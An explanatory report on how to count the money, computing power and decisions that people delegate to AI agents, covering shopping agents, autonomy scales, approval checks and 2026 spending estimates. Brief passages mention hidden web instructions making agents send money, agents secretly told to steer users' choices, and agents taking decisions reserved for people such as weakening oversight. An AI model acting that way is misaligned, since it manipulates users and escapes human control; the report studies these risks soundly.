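# Measuring and forecasting the money and decisions delegated to AI agents

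## What does it mean to hand money or decisions to an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as a web browser, a payment wallet or a code editor, to reach a goal that someone gave it. People and firms use agents to write software, answer email, book travel and buy goods. In delegating this work, users give the agent the power to act or choose on their behalf, within limits they can change. Any estimate of how much people delegate depends first on whether it measures money, computing power or decisions, whether it covers what agents have done or what they are free to do, and whether it includes the many older programs that also act without a person.

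### How an agent acts

The core of an AI agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produces text in reply to text. On its own, the model can draft an email but cannot send it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes today's agents as language models with added memory and tools, and sorts the tools by their effect. Perception tools read data, for example by searching for concert tickets, and reasoning tools analyse it. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending a message or transferring cryptocurrency.

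An agent works in a loop. The model reads the goal and a record of what has happened so far, picks a tool and writes an instruction for it. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and returns the result, which the model uses to pick the next step. The loop continues until the model treats the goal as reached or has to stop for a person. The model chooses the steps as the work proceeds, whereas a conventional program follows steps a programmer wrote beforehand. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the example of office email, where a chatbot helps with the wording but an agent could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out an answer and send it.

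The loop runs under permissions, which determine what the agent may do without asking, while its tools determine what it can do at all. Stein argues that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone has configured it, not on which tools it has. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run through many steps from a single prompt if the user's settings allow it. Voice assistants such as Siri return to the user for input at most steps.

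Personal agents reached large numbers of people only in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) put the number above 11 million by 9 November, and the British launch followed later that month. OpenAI introduced its agents, called Dots, on 29 September. Among individual users, only ChatGPT Pro subscribers had access at first, but OpenAI extended it to subscribers of the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but that figure includes people who don't have a Dot. Agents that write software have a longer history, and most publicly recorded agent tools are for software work.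 Of the 177,436 tools that Stein collected, 67% were for such work, and they accounted for 90% of downloads. Shopping agents are still few, but their number is growing quickly. *Data* (Konrad, 2026) reported in October that about 200 agents could pay through Stripe's Link wallet, up from about 70 in September.

### One purchase, from request to payment

Suppose a user in the United States asks a dot to buy size 9 running shoes for under $120. The user granted the first permissions before making this request. They added a payment card to ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature for agents, and may also have let the dot sign in to websites through a password manager, an option that *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes. The user grants these permissions once, and they also apply to later errands.

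The request comes next. A person typed it here, but an agent can also start an errand without a new request. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) mentions a standing assignment to watch an internet bill. If the price goes up, the dot flags the rise and looks for a better deal.

The dot searches unattended, opening shops, comparing sizes and delivery dates, discarding nearly everything it finds and settling on one pair. Most of the choosing happens during this search, but no step needs the user's approval, and the user may have closed the app by then.

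Shops decide whether an AI agent can buy from them. *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026) reports that Shopify lets Meta's agent, Muse, check out at stores on its platform, while Amazon blocks Muse from its site. A user who sees only the agent's final proposal may never learn which offers the agent couldn't access.

An agent using ChatGPT Wallet has to stop at checkout so the user can review the items, the total and the chosen card, then approve the purchase with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). Engineers call this a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action, or be able to stop it, before it takes effect. Meta also requires a separate approval for each purchase made through Muse, even when the shopper has already connected the store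 and saved a way to pay, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

How much the check catches depends on how closely the person looks. Someone who looks only at the total may not notice that the agent chose the wrong shoe size. Agents do choose badly. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase that met the shopper's needs or in a suitable suggestion.

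Once the user approves the purchase, the card network issues a token, which is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The agent pays with the token and never sees the real card number, but the charge goes to the real card. The purchase can still fail because the fraud-detection software at the shop's checkout, which the user doesn't control, may mistake the agent for a criminal's bot and decline the payment.

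OpenAI intends to change the approval step and expects users to eventually delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Under a rule such as "clothing, up to $150 a month", the agent would buy the shoes before anyone had reviewed the purchase.

### Money, computing power and decisions

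The same purchase can be measured in three ways. The first is the money, say $110. The second is the computing power that data centres used to run the model through all those web pages. Computing power matters in its own right. When Ortiz asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, why Dots had started on the Pro plan alone, part of the answer was that they need so much of it. Agents can also direct computing power beyond what they run on, as when a programming agent starts a batch of tests on rented servers. The third measure is the number of decisions: which pair, which shop, which delivery date, and perhaps the purchase itself. People disagree on whether a choice belongs to the agent if a person approved it with a fingerprint.

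These numbers can't be converted into one another. An agent that spends a night reworking a company's software uses a great deal of computing power and makes hundreds of small choices, but buys nothing. An agent that renews a $2,000 insurance policy may need only a minute of computing and a single choice. Ranking the two by money puts the insurance agent first and the programming agent at zero, even though people use agents most for software.

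### What agents have used and what they may use

The money, computing power and decisions handed to an agent can each be measured as use or as permission. Use is what the agent has spent, run or decided. Permission is what it could spend, run or decide without further approval from a person. If a thousand users each allow an agent $500 a month, and each agent spends $40, use is $40,000 a month and permission is $500,000. A payment company's sales report would show the $40,000, but the $500,000 is the relevant figure for estimating how much a faulty update to the agent could cost those users in a month.

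The amount agents are allowed to spend and the amount they actually spend can change separately. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that demand for the agent was so high that Meta's chief executive had to get Stripe to raise credit limits. A higher limit immediately increases what agents are allowed to spend, but actual spending may rise later or not at all.

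Requiring approval for each purchase keeps the gap small. Muse, for example, can pay through Link with a virtual card that works only for the purchase the user has just approved, so the agent has almost no spending power between purchases. Monthly allowances of the kind OpenAI expects would widen the gap as soon as users turned them on. Agents would not yet have bought more than usual, so a tally of completed sales would not show the change.

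The distinction between permission and use also applies beyond money. A Muse user can let the agent read email without letting it send any, and an agent with both permissions may go weeks without sending a message. Similarly, Stein's download figures show that people downloaded tools for agents, but not whether the agents ever used them. Account totals, such as Meta's 11 million, are an even weaker measure of use, since a person can open an account and delegate nothing.

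### Agents and older automation

Software spent money without anyone approving each transaction long before language models could operate a browser. These older systems differ from agents, and from one another, in how much a person decides in advance.

| System | What a person fixes beforehand | What the software chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Standing order at a bank | Payee, amount and dates | Nothing |
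| Fixed trading rule | The condition and the trade, such as "sell if the price falls below $50" | Nothing; it only checks the condition |
| Automatic ad bidding | Budget, audience and aim of the campaign | The bid for each advertising slot |
| AI agent | A goal, a set of tools and some limits | The steps and their order, often among options that nobody listed |

A standing order is easy to distinguish from an AI agent, because every payment carries out a choice that a person made in full. Ad bidding is harder to distinguish, because the software chooses among real alternatives many times a second and no person sees the individual bids. By that test, an advertiser delegates more to the software than a shopper delegates to a dot. Unlike an AI agent, though, the bidding software can only bid. Stein similarly distinguishes trading agents from narrow trade-execution software, because agents can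 devise and carry out new strategies and adapt them more readily.

The two kinds of system also work in sequence. Muse can set up advertising campaigns for small businesses, but *Meta Muse for Small Business Links Shopify and Stripe* (Cross, 2026) found that each new campaign stays paused until a person activates it. Bidding software can then spend the budget one ad slot at a time without further approval. A count restricted to AI agents may record no delegated money because a person started the campaign, while a count of everything that software spends by itself would include the whole budget.

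A total therefore means little unless its compiler says which systems it includes. If it includes trading programs and ad auctions, it was already very large before the first personal agent went on sale, and the arrival of Muse and Dots would hardly change it. If trading programs and ad auctions are left out, the total starts close to zero and grows fast. Both totals can be correct, but comparing one firm's narrow count with another's broad one will show a boom or a collapse that never happened.

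### Who wants the figures

Firms that sell agents, or plan for customers who use them, want to know how many purchases agents complete and how fast the number is rising. Wahba reports that Michael Fiddelke, the chief executive of the retailer Target, told analysts in November that agents accounted for only a small amount of sales but that Target had to be at the forefront of any change in how people buy. Meta has a more direct interest because it plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, which also gives it a reason to define "helps" broadly.

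Regulators need to see where agent use is concentrated and what would happen if many agents failed at once. Stein's study included a trial with the UK's financial authorities that tracked tools for making payments and trades. One worry behind such monitoring is that many agents running on the same few models might withdraw money from banks at the same time. Stein describes such structural risks as mostly theoretical so far. Consumer protection and privacy are more immediate concerns, and British regulators had raised consumer risks before Muse arrived in the UK.

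A third group of researchers worries about misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Misalignment differs from a mistake, such as ordering the wrong shoe size by accident, and from misuse, such as a criminal hiding instructions on a web page to make a visiting agent send money. These researchers study exposure, which is the harm that agents could do with the powers they hold if they acted against their users' interests. Exposure can be large even if agents never misbehave. According to Stein, the underlying model determines how strongly an agent tends towards misaligned behaviour, and the agent's tools determine whether that tendency can lead to a harmful act. It is debatable whether growing delegation makes society less safe, but to estimate exposure at all, researchers need figures on agents' permissions: their spending limits, their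 access to accounts, and the actions they may take without approval.

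## What counts as one delegated decision?

A claim such as "agents make 90% of our purchasing decisions" depends on what counts as one decision, which decisions are included in the total, and whether large decisions are weighted more than small ones. It also depends on whether a decision still counts as the agent's after a person has approved it. A hypothetical firm shows how much these counting rules can change the percentage.

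### One firm, four correct answers

The firm makes 1,000 purchases a month. Its agent buys small supplies without asking anyone. For mid-sized orders, the agent picks a product and a supplier, and a manager approves the proposal. People handle the largest contracts themselves.

| Purchases | Number | Price each | Total | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 900 | $40 | $36,000 | The agent alone |
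| Mid-sized | 95 | $2,000 | $190,000 | The agent proposes, the manager approves |
| Large | 5 | $100,000 | $500,000 | People |

The agent alone decides 900 of the 1,000 purchases, so its count share is 90%. Those purchases total $36,000 out of $726,000, so its value share is about 5%. If approved proposals also count as the agent's decisions, the count share rises to 99.5% and the value share to about 31%. The agent's vendor could advertise the 99.5% and the firm's auditor could report the 5%, both using accurate order data.

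### The unit

These figures count each purchase as one decision, which is convenient because every purchase leaves an invoice. A much smaller unit is the tool call, recorded in the agent's log. Each call is a single instruction to a tool, such as opening a web page or submitting an order. If the agent opens 30 pages before each small purchase, the log holds 27,900 calls for 900 orders. A less efficient agent that opened 60 pages before each purchase would appear to make almost twice as many decisions while buying the same things.

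A task is a larger unit than a purchase, since "restock the kitchen" may take a dozen orders. A policy is larger still. If a manager writes the rule "when fewer than ten boxes of paper remain, order twenty more from this supplier", the manager has made one decision and the software only carries it out. If the agent picked the supplier, the quantity and the reorder point, the agent made one decision that affects every later order, although the invoices look the same in both cases.

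Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used very different units for its own agents. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the company analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that its monitoring software had blocked about 0.002% of them before they took effect. To estimate how much of its research Claude leads, Anthropic instead sorted about 15,000 tasks from July's work records into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level. An agent that repairs a fault in some code might make hundreds of decisions by the first method, while the second would count the whole repair as one example of one category. Single actions are the right unit for a monitor that has to stop harmful ones, but a poor unit for finding out which parts of a job people still do.

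### The denominator

The forecast that agents will make 15% of daily work decisions by 2028 also requires a count of all the decisions that people and software make at work. Nobody has that count, and many of those decisions, such as which email to answer first, leave no record.

A firm can instead measure the agent's share of recorded decisions, but this will tend to overstate the agent's part because software logs an agent's choices far more fully than a person's. A manager who chooses a supplier over the phone may leave one line in a file, while an agent doing the same job leaves a full history.

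The firm could also leave out small decisions. Counting only purchases above $1,000 leaves 100, and the agent decides none of them alone. Including approved proposals raises its share to 95% by count and about 28% by value. A minimum stake removes trivial $40 orders, but it also hides any harm that builds up through many small decisions.

Agents can also increase the total number of decisions. Someone who used to review their internet contract once a year may have an agent check prices every night. The agent then makes 365 small decisions a year, nearly all of them to do nothing. Its share of decisions rises steeply, although the person has handed over only one decision a year.

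### The weight

Price is an imperfect measure of what a decision puts at risk. The firm could return a $2,000 laptop for a fee of, say, 5% and lose only $100, but it would lose the full $2,000 on brochures printed with the wrong date. A count could instead weight each purchase by the money the firm would lose if it changed its mind.

Other decisions, such as deleting a customer database, have no price but may be impossible to reverse. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a paper from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) single out decisions that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if they were wrong. Their examples include approving a costly training run, releasing a model and weakening the oversight of AI agents. They want AI companies to list the decisions they reserve for people and describe every case in which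 an agent made one anyway. For rare decisions, such a record is more useful than a percentage. The purchasing firm's five large contracts are 0.5% of its decisions, so the agent's monthly share of decisions by count would barely change if it took over all five.

### Who decides when a person signs?

The treatment of approved proposals made the largest difference to the firm's value share, and economic theory bears on that choice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that advise managers. Real authority goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative, so a system that draws up the options can acquire it even if managers keep final approval.

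Aghion and Tirole's model has a manager and a subordinate who must choose among several projects. Some of the projects would be disastrous, so picking one blindly is worse than doing nothing. Both can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. Call the manager's chance of finding out *E* and the subordinate's chance *e*. A manager who knows the projects picks the one they like best. A manager who doesn't know them accepts the subordinate's recommendation, as long as the two want similar enough things for that to beat doing nothing. The subordinate therefore controls the outcome with probability

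(1 − *E*) × *e*

even though the manager could refuse every time.

At the purchasing firm, the agent always researches the options, so *e* is close to 1. Suppose the manager needs half an hour to check a proposal properly, including looking at suppliers the agent left out, and has nine and a half hours a month to do this. That is enough for 19 of the 95 proposals, so *E* is 0.2. The agent has real authority over the other 76, which are worth $152,000. Including the small purchases, the agent has real authority over 97.6% of decisions by count and about 26% by value. Both figures depend on how much time the manager has for checking, which purchasing records do not include.

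They also change with the workload. If the agent starts sending 190 proposals a month and the manager's hours stay the same, *E* falls to 0.1, even though no one's formal rights have changed. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, base a model of the economy on this imbalance. In their model, the cost of having AI do a piece of work falls quickly, while human time limits how much of that work people can check. They expect firms to use more and more unchecked work because each firm gains by doing so. This prediction is theoretical, but the arithmetic behind it already applies to any manager with fixed hours.

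A manager who reads every proposal closely may still have little control. Suppose 40 suppliers sell a suitable printer and the agent presents three. The manager compares them carefully and picks one, but the agent has already ruled out the other 37 suppliers. If one of those sold the same printer at half the price, the manager could not learn that from the shortlist, which is why the half-hour check above had to include suppliers outside it.

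A firm can benefit when an agent holds real authority. If the agent's preferred option is also the firm's best choice nine times out of ten, approving 76 proposals a month unread leads to about eight poor purchases and saves 38 hours of checking. Many firms would accept that. Aghion and Tirole likewise described a trade-off between keeping control and encouraging a subordinate's initiative. But even when the firm benefits, the agent is still making the choices, not the manager.

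Some of the control may lie outside the firm. Park notes that a firm can rewrite its agent's instructions but can't undo the training through which the vendor gave the model its values. Park gave several models 20 business dilemmas, each with two options, and then legitimate reasons to change their recommendations. A Llama model from Meta changed its recommendations much less readily after this kind of training than before it. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least as rigid, but the cause is less certain because Park couldn't compare them with versions from before this training. A manager who rejects a proposal and asks for another may therefore get the vendor's preference again.

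There is still little evidence on how people respond to an agent's proposals. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secretly been told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The figure fits the theory, but it overstates the agent's influence, since some participants would have picked that option without advice. A high approval rate in ordinary use is just as ambiguous, because it could mean either that the agent's proposals are good or that the manager approves them carelessly.

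Pistillo and colleagues suggest separating the two explanations by planting flawed proposals and counting how many the reviewers reject. If the firm planted ten bad orders among the 95 and the manager stopped two, the firm would have a rough estimate of *E* without asking the manager. Reviewers who suspect a test will look harder than usual, so the estimate would probably be too high.

### Scales of autonomy

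Most existing measures grade how independently an AI system works and don't count its decisions. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) separates authority, meaning the decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. An agent with permission to spend $40 that asks the manager every time has the authority but little autonomy.

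One approach sorts delegation into five levels according to where the agent takes over from the person. At the first level, the agent only carries out tasks that a person has set. At the second, it also works out the tasks, at the third it breaks the goal into smaller goals, and at the top two it interprets the goal. A person owns the goal at every level. Under this approach, an agent told to "keep the office running" ranks well above one given a shopping list, even if both buy the same supplies.

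A high score on such a measure doesn't mean the agent decides well. Trumpler and colleagues tested a task-by-task autonomy score in a simulated beer supply chain and found it was only weakly linked to costs. More autonomy helped the companies furthest from the consumer and hurt those closest.

The most prominent scale in 2026 covers AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) broke the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5. It modeled the list on O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. Anthropic adopted the ratings as "automation levels", AL0 to AL5.

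| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| AL1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up or polishing text | The work, much as before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review everything |
| AL3 | Large pieces of the task under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
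| AL4 | Most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve the result |
| AL5 | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that in August 2026 Claude was working at AL3 or above in more than 90% of the company's AI research and development. Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and no part that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. The delegated share was therefore above 90% if delegation starts at AL3, 26% if it starts at AL4, and zero if it starts at AL5. Starting at AL3 is generous, because people still make the decisions at that level. At AL4 a person still approves the result, so the 26% raises the same question as the firm's 95 proposals.

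The ratings involve a lot of judgement. Epoch AI called its scores quite subjective. At Anthropic, Claude investigated how people and AI had done each task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, so any bias the two share would affect the result.

The score also depends on which tasks are listed. Pistillo and colleagues note that Epoch AI's list includes the choice of the next experiment but omits safety-critical decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. A company could delegate that decision to an agent without changing its score. They also ask for a separate level for each task, because an average can hide a single line of research in which AI leads every task.

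### Scoring an agent's code

Outsiders can rarely watch an agent at work, but many agents' code is public. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) read that code and gave agents a low, middle or high autonomy grade on each of five attributes. Two concern impact: which actions the program allows, and whether it runs in a sealed-off environment or has free access to the computer and the internet. The other three concern oversight: whether the developer fixed the sequence of steps, how often the agent must consult a person, and whether anyone can see what it is doing.

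Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for making agents. Eight got the highest grade for actions, generally because they could write and run their own code, which allows almost anything. Seven got the highest grade for human involvement because their working agents never had to consult the user. The researchers agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement on actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add custom tools that are hard to assess from the code.

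These grades measure what an agent is allowed to do, not how it is used, and the method needs no cooperation from the agent's users. It works less well for approval. AutoGen's setting for human input has three values: always, never, and only when the agent is about to finish. None of these describes the purchasing firm's agent, which asks above a certain price. Cihon and colleagues also found programs in which one agent consulted the user while others worked in the background without any check. They leave open whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several ways to find information. They suggest that the answer depends on which actions need approval.

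### "Solely automated" decisions in European law

European courts have had to settle similar questions. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a token click by an employee does not take a decision outside the rule, although it would on a literal reading. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

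In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied that reasoning to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app after software flagged them for fraud. The court considered the role of Uber's staff little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

The EU's Court of Justice went further that December in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority over the loan, but SCHUFA had real authority if the lender relied heavily on its score.

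The order in which a website shows its content might count as a decision. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) leave open the possibility that a recommender system makes a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR when it presents particular content to a user, notably where the consequences for that person can be serious. A system could therefore make a decision even when the user still chooses what to click. An agent's shortlist of job applicants or tenants would be a stronger candidate than a video feed.

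Article 22 is of limited use for counting decisions. It applies only to decisions about people, so a firm's order for printer paper falls outside it, whatever the price. It is also used to settle whether a particular disputed decision meets its test, and firms don't have to publish how many of their decisions would.

### A public register of automated decisions

Content moderation is one of the few fields in which companies must publish records of individual decisions. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, a platform that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account must normally give the user a statement of reasons. All but the smallest platforms must also file the statement in the DSA Transparency Database, which anyone can search. Each entry records whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partly or not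 at all automated.

The register began in September 2023. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci audited the 353 million entries that eight large social media platforms filed in its first 100 days, about 3.5 million a day. A considerable part of the data was inconsistent, and X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. The researchers also compared the entries with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that the platforms had followed the register's structure only in part, partly because it did not fit everything they needed to report. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* brought large platforms, search engines and national regulators together on 2 December 2026 to discuss the register and the transparency reports.

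Even if platforms reported perfectly, someone would still have to choose the unit, the denominator and what counts as approval. Hiding one comment and closing an account with a million followers each count as one entry. The register contains only restrictions, so it omits the far more numerous posts that software checked and left alone. The law also exempts bulk commercial spam, which platforms remove largely by machine. "Partly automated" can describe a moderator who investigates for an hour or one who presses a button after two seconds, and each platform picks the label for its own decisions.

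Still, the three-way label has an advantage over a single percentage, because it keeps doubtful cases apart from clear ones. Applied to the purchasing firm, the yardsticks give these results:

| Yardstick | What gets the rating | 900 small purchases | 95 approved proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL5 | A type of task | AL5, if nobody reviews them | AL4 |
| Code score of Cihon and colleagues | The agent's program | One set of grades for the whole program | The same grades |
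| GDPR Article 22 | A decision about a person | Outside the test | Outside the test |
| DSA register's labels | A single decision | Fully automated | Partly automated |

### A working definition

From here on, a delegated decision is a choice among real alternatives that takes effect without a person having made it. A choice takes effect when it changes something outside the agent, so a purchase or a sent message counts, but opening a web page doesn't. A person has made the choice if they fixed it in advance, as with a standing order at a bank, or if they had the information, time and power to choose differently and used them. Approved proposals count separately as "approved" unless there is evidence of how closely the reviewer looked. Under these rules, 90% of the purchasing firm's decisions are delegated, 9.5% are approved and 0.5% are human. By value, the shares are about 5%, 26% and 69%.

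## How much money do AI agents spend today?

From Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026, the payment processor Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders placed by AI agents. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) takes this figure from the New York Times and compares it with the $40 billion in total payments Stripe handled over the same weekend in 2025, which would put the agents' share at about 0.05%. Salesforce (2025), which sells software to retailers, credited "AI and agents" with $67 billion of sales in Cyber Week 2025, about 20% of the worldwide total.

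Stripe counted agentic orders, which are purchases that an agent itself completes, including the payment. Salesforce counted AI-influenced sales, which are purchases in which AI played any part, whoever placed the order. For example, *美国AI代理购物迎来“黑五”大考* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that Muse tried to buy windscreen wipers from the car-parts chain AutoZone, waited 17 hours and then suggested that the user order them from Amazon. If the user did, that purchase was an AI-influenced sale but not an agentic order.

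### What Stripe's $20 million covers

Stripe's Link wallet lets a shopper's agent pay, and its Agentic Commerce Suite lets shops sell inside AI apps. Stripe launched the suite in 2025 and opened Link to agents in spring 2026. Landymore's article doesn't make clear whether the $20 million covers both products.

The other evidence is mixed. *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Stripe's growth figures for the day drew on data from both Stripe and Link, which favours the wider reading. But Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, told the Times that the technology was three months old. That fits Muse, which launched in September and pays through Link, better than it fits the older suite.

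The answer probably changes the total by only a few million dollars. Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, reports in *Agentic BFCM 2026* (2026) that three agents that pay through Link (Muse, Grok and Instinct) accounted for 78% of the agentic orders it saw in the week of 23 November. If the $20 million covers Link alone and Stripe's mix of agents is similar, adding the remaining agents would bring the total to about $26 million.

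Purchases that Stripe doesn't record could matter more. Stripe can't count an order if the agent pays without Link at a shop that uses another processor, and Link's agent service is open only to shoppers in the United States and Canada. Figures for Muse suggest that these unrecorded purchases could be large. 凤凰网 reports that about a quarter of Muse's 10 million users shop with it and that their orders average about $200. One order from each of those shoppers would total $500 million in Muse's first six weeks. Stripe recorded about $5 million a day from all agents at the busiest time of the year, a rate that would total $210 million over six weeks. Either many of these Muse shoppers only browse, or many of their purchases don't appear in Stripe's count.

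The 0.05% is also based on last year's total. FF News' *Businesses on Stripe Processed More Than $40 Billion* reports that total for the 2025 weekend across 578 million transactions, an average of about $69 each. Stripe's annual volume grew 34% in 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Stripe appraises agentic commerce landscape in 2025 annual letter*. If the weekend's payments grew at the same rate, the 2026 total was about $54 billion and the agents' share was nearer 0.04%. Agents' share of retail purchases alone would be higher, because Stripe's customers include software companies, whose subscriptions a shopping agent would rarely buy.

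People may also have approved much of the $20 million in purchases. When Stripe opened Link to agents, users had to review and approve each spending request, according to Shopifreaks' *Stripe introduces Link, a consumer digital wallet* (2026). Meta requires the same for every Muse purchase. Users who approve a purchase this way have not delegated the decision to the agent. The $20 million measures purchases that agents carried out, and the amount they spent without a person's approval is smaller, perhaps much smaller.

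Even so, Faisal reports that agents' spending on Black Friday was 95% higher than on the previous Friday. The number of shoppers using agents rose 49% and the number of purchases 71%, so the average shopper made about 15% more purchases, and the average purchase was about 14% larger. A third of the shoppers had never used an agent to buy anything before. Most people spend more on Black Friday anyway, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the spread of agents and how much from the sales. Tedeschi said Stripe was happy with the growth, while Brian Stempeck, whose company tracks how AI models portray brands, called it "definitely disappointing".

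### Why Salesforce's figure is thousands of times larger

Salesforce's $67 billion is 3,350 times Stripe's $20 million, partly because the two companies started from different sales totals. Salesforce estimated sales for the whole industry worldwide over seven days, at $336.6 billion. Stripe counted payments through its own systems over four days, which totaled about $40 billion. The difference between these totals accounts for a factor of about 8.

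The remaining factor of 400 comes from the share credited to AI, which is 20% in one case and 0.05% in the other. Suppose a retailer's website recommends a $100 lamp to a shopper, its chatbot answers a question about returns, and the shopper buys the lamp. Salesforce's definition covers personalised recommendations and customer service conversations, so the $100 can count as AI-influenced. The purchase isn't an agentic order, because the shopper chose the lamp and paid for it. If Muse had bought the lamp, the $100 would belong in both counts.

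An influenced sale might have happened without AI. The shopper may have wanted that lamp from the start, and Salesforce's release gives no estimate of how many purchases would have happened anyway. Online shops have also used software to suggest products since the 1990s, so some of the $67 billion may reflect technology that retailers had long before chatbots.

Salesforce's method also adds uncertainty. The company analysed the activity of more than 1.5 billion shoppers in over 89 countries, then applied "several factors" to extrapolate to the wider retail industry. The release omits those factors and how recently a shopper must have seen a recommendation for the purchase to count. Salesforce's *AI and agents account for $262 billion of 2025 holiday spend* uses the same method for November and December and again attributes 20% of sales to AI. The two results share their assumptions, so the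 second does little to confirm the first.

*Salesforce Data* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) reports that Salesforce forecast $75.8 billion in "AI-driven sales" for Cyber Week 2026. Salesforce expected total spending of $357 billion, according to *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen* (Hale, 2026), so AI's share would be 21%. That is a rise of about one percentage point in the year when personal agents reached the mass market. If most of these sales come from recommendations, the total would hardly change even if orders placed by agents grew a hundredfold. *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) reports an early result, a 67% rise in US traffic from AI, but this measures visits, not sales.

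Some estimates fall between these extremes. The consultancy Kearney, which Wahba cites, found that Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion in incremental sales last year, meaning sales that Amazon wouldn't otherwise have made. That is about 2% of the company's business. This is a stricter measure than counting every sale the assistant influenced, but customers may still have placed every order themselves.

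Consumers' habits also help explain the gap. 虎嗅网's *美国黑五消费* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, argues that online shops have already made payment quick, so people save more time by handing over the work of deciding what to buy. In PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026), Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, likewise says that consumers shop with AI but don't yet let agents control the payment. A survey for Visa found that 54% of American adults had used AI for a shopping task and 23% trusted it to handle a transaction, Wahba reports. The National Retail Federation found that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI over the holiday weekend, according to Bisaha's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026). These surveys don't measure spending, and the 59% includes shoppers who ask a chatbot for a single gift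 idea.

### A middle estimate

The consultancy Bain estimates that agentic purchases make up 0.4% of the world's e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value, according to *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026). That would be $20 of every $10,000 spent online, compared with $5 at Stripe's rate and about $2,000 at Salesforce's.

Bain's definition of agentic commerce may be broader than Stripe's. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Bain defined it that year as purchases that agents "initiate, influence or complete", and included agents that retailers run on their own sites. If the 0.4% is based on that definition, it includes purchases that people completed themselves.

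Adobe, whose software tracks visits and sales for many retailers, estimated that Americans spent $13.1 billion online on Black Friday, 虎嗅网 reports. If Bain's worldwide share of 0.2% holds in the United States, agents would account for about $26 million of that, and for about $100 million over four such days, which is five times Stripe's count. Since Stripe misses some purchases and Bain may include too many, American agents probably spent between $20 million and $100 million over the weekend.

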